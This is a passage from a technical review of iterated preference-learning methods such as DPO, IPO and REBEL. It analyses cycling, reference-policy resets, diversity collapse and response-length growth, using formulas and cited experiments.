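where a is the amount by which each win rate exceeds one half. In this example a is 0.3 and the factor is 1.73, so the swings grow. Taking half the responses from a fixed policy that writes all three equally often reduces the factor to 0.87, and the policy returns to the equal split. Doubling β to 0.2 has the same effect. If the reference moves fully to the current policy each round, the factor is always above 1 and the policy never settles.

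DPO is more sensitive than IPO because its term containing a is 16 times as large. With a fixed reference, fully on-policy sampling and β = 0.1, a cycle in which each response beats the next only 55% of the time is enough to keep DPO from settling. The methods of Ye and colleagues and Lee and colleagues avoid this by computing the equilibrium directly in each round.

For general preferences, Chen and colleagues prove that IPO converges from any starting point if

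α + λ·‖P − ½‖/(2β) < 1,

where P is the table of win probabilities and the norm measures how far they depart from one half. With K responses, the norm can be as large as (K − 1)/2, so for text the condition could require an absurdly large β. It shows which settings help but can't be used to choose their values.

They also ran the updates for 3,000 rounds on preferences built from human scores in NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. To compare two responses, they picked one of five scored qualities at random, such as helpfulness or verbosity, and turned the score difference into a win probability. The resulting preferences were strongly transitive for 4,924 prompts and cyclic for only 118. In the cyclic cases, the swings were larger on average when the reference moved further or β was smaller. They trained no language model, and the cycles came from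 judging different pairs by different qualities, so the test doesn't show how often real raters produce cycles.

### Resetting the reference policy each round

Consistent preferences lead to a different failure if the developer makes each new policy the next round's reference. Suppose every update is exact and the reward r is known. The first update gives a policy proportional to π0·exp(r/β). The second multiplies this by exp(r/β) again, and after K rounds

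π_K(a) ∝ π0(a)·exp(K·r(a)/β).

This is the target policy for a KL weight of β/K, so the penalty gets weaker every round although β never changes. In the three-response example with β = 2, the policy generates C 4% of the time after one round, 15% after two, 72% after four and 99.6% after eight. As K grows, the probability of the response with the highest reward approaches 1. If π0 were the reference in every round, exact updates would keep the probability of C at 4%.

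Moving the reference part of the way has a milder effect of the same kind. With DPO and Bradley-Terry preferences, the policy converges to the target for a KL weight of (1 − α)·β. If α is 0.9, the effective β is a tenth of what the developer intended.

Chen and colleagues prove that full resets drive the policy's entropy to zero for both IPO and DPO if preferences are strictly ranked and strongly transitive. Their conclusion that more on-policy sampling makes the policy more concentrated is less well supported. For IPO with a partly fixed reference, their bound on concentration depends on λ(1 − λ), so it is strongest when half the responses come from the current policy and uninformative when all of them do. Their experiments used only λ = 1/2. For DPO with exact Bradley-Terry preferences and a fixed π0, the sampling policy doesn't change the result, so on-policy sampling can't cause collapse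 by itself.

A developer can also move the reference and correct the reward to compensate. If each round uses r − β·log(π_k/π0) in place of r, where π_k is the current policy, the accumulated tilt cancels:

π_k·exp(r/β)·(π0/π_k) = π0·exp(r/β).

Kim and colleagues tested this in their chat experiment, where a reward model was the rater. They compared REBEL, which trains a policy to match differences in reward scores and resets the reference each round, with a version that uses the corrected reward. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

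| Round | Reference reset (%) | Reset with corrected reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 42.2 |
| 3 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| 5 | 42.9 | 44.1 |

The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. In the first round the current policy is still π0, so the correction is zero and the two methods should be identical. Yet their first-round scores differ by 1.8 points, more than the 1.2-point gap at the end. The correction was also weak, with a coefficient of 0.0003, while REBEL's schedule sets β to 0.01 from the third round. If both methods followed that schedule, the correction removed only about 3% of the accumulated tilt in each of the last three rounds.

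### Why developers move the reference anyway

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty, which favor different reference policies. π0 is the better reference for keeping the output varied, but the latest policy is better for keeping the policy close to responses that the reward model can judge, because it wrote the responses in the newest comparisons.

A fixed reference also limits how much reward the policy can get. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists this limit among the known drawbacks of KL constraints. In the example with β = 2, the target policy writes C only 4% of the time, however many labels the developer collects. A developer might choose this β because the first reward model is unreliable, then want to let the policy move further from the reference once the reward model improves. Developers may also want to change the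 reference for practical reasons, such as keeping up with a newer version of the underlying model.

But with exact updates, a developer can get the same gradual path by keeping π0 as the reference and lowering β to β/2, β/3 and so on, which makes the weakening penalty a deliberate choice. A moving reference also makes mistakes harder to correct, because the policy after K rounds depends on the sum of all K reward estimates. If the first estimate overrates a response by 1 and β is 0.1, the response's odds stay 22,000 times too high, even if every later estimate is right. With a fixed π0, a better estimate replaces the old one.

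I would therefore treat a moving reference mainly as a way to lower β, and a riskier one than lowering it directly.

### Narrower output

A policy's responses can become less varied even with a fixed reference, which makes the pairs it generates less informative. Anthropic served several checkpoints at once in 2022 partly because of this concern. Most measurements of this loss of variety come from single training runs or from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, not from repeated rounds of preference learning.

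*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two versions of a model, Think and Instruct, through fine-tuning on example responses, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Averaged over 15 tasks, fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in Think and 38% in Instruct. DPO removed more from Instruct than from Think, which had little diversity left. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity. Much of the narrowing can therefore happen when the developer creates π0, before the first comparison. A penalty that keeps the policy close to π0 can't restore the diversity already lost.

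Losing variety on some prompts can also reduce it on others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made a model's answers less varied even on training questions it had not yet solved, where it still needed to try different approaches. The calculations with three responses miss this effect because they treat each prompt separately. In a real network, becoming confident on easy prompts could make good answers to hard ones rarer in the next batch.

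*Scaling Up RL* (2025) tested remedies for entropy loss in long training runs on reasoning. A small KL penalty (weight 0.0001) slowed the loss and kept the policy from drifting far from its reference. An adaptive bonus, which rewards varied output only when entropy falls below a chosen level, also helped but needed careful tuning. Neither result shows how much variety a policy would keep over many rounds of human comparisons.

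### Longer responses

Length is a common target of overoptimisation, and responses in Xiong and colleagues' hybrid runs got longer from round to round, but such growth is not inevitable. If longer answers caused a model's gains on AlpacaEval, its uncorrected win rate would rise faster than its length-corrected one. In Kim and colleagues' chat experiment, the corrected rate rose by 13.5 points over three rounds of on-policy DPO, and the uncorrected rate by 12.2. When they trained on the reward model's predicted probabilities instead of its choices, the uncorrected rate rose slightly faster after the first round, by 7.0 points against 6.1, which may reflect some lengthening.

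Correcting the benchmark doesn't change what the policy learns, so the developer has to change the reward. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier work that separates the part of the reward that depends on length from the part that depends on quality.
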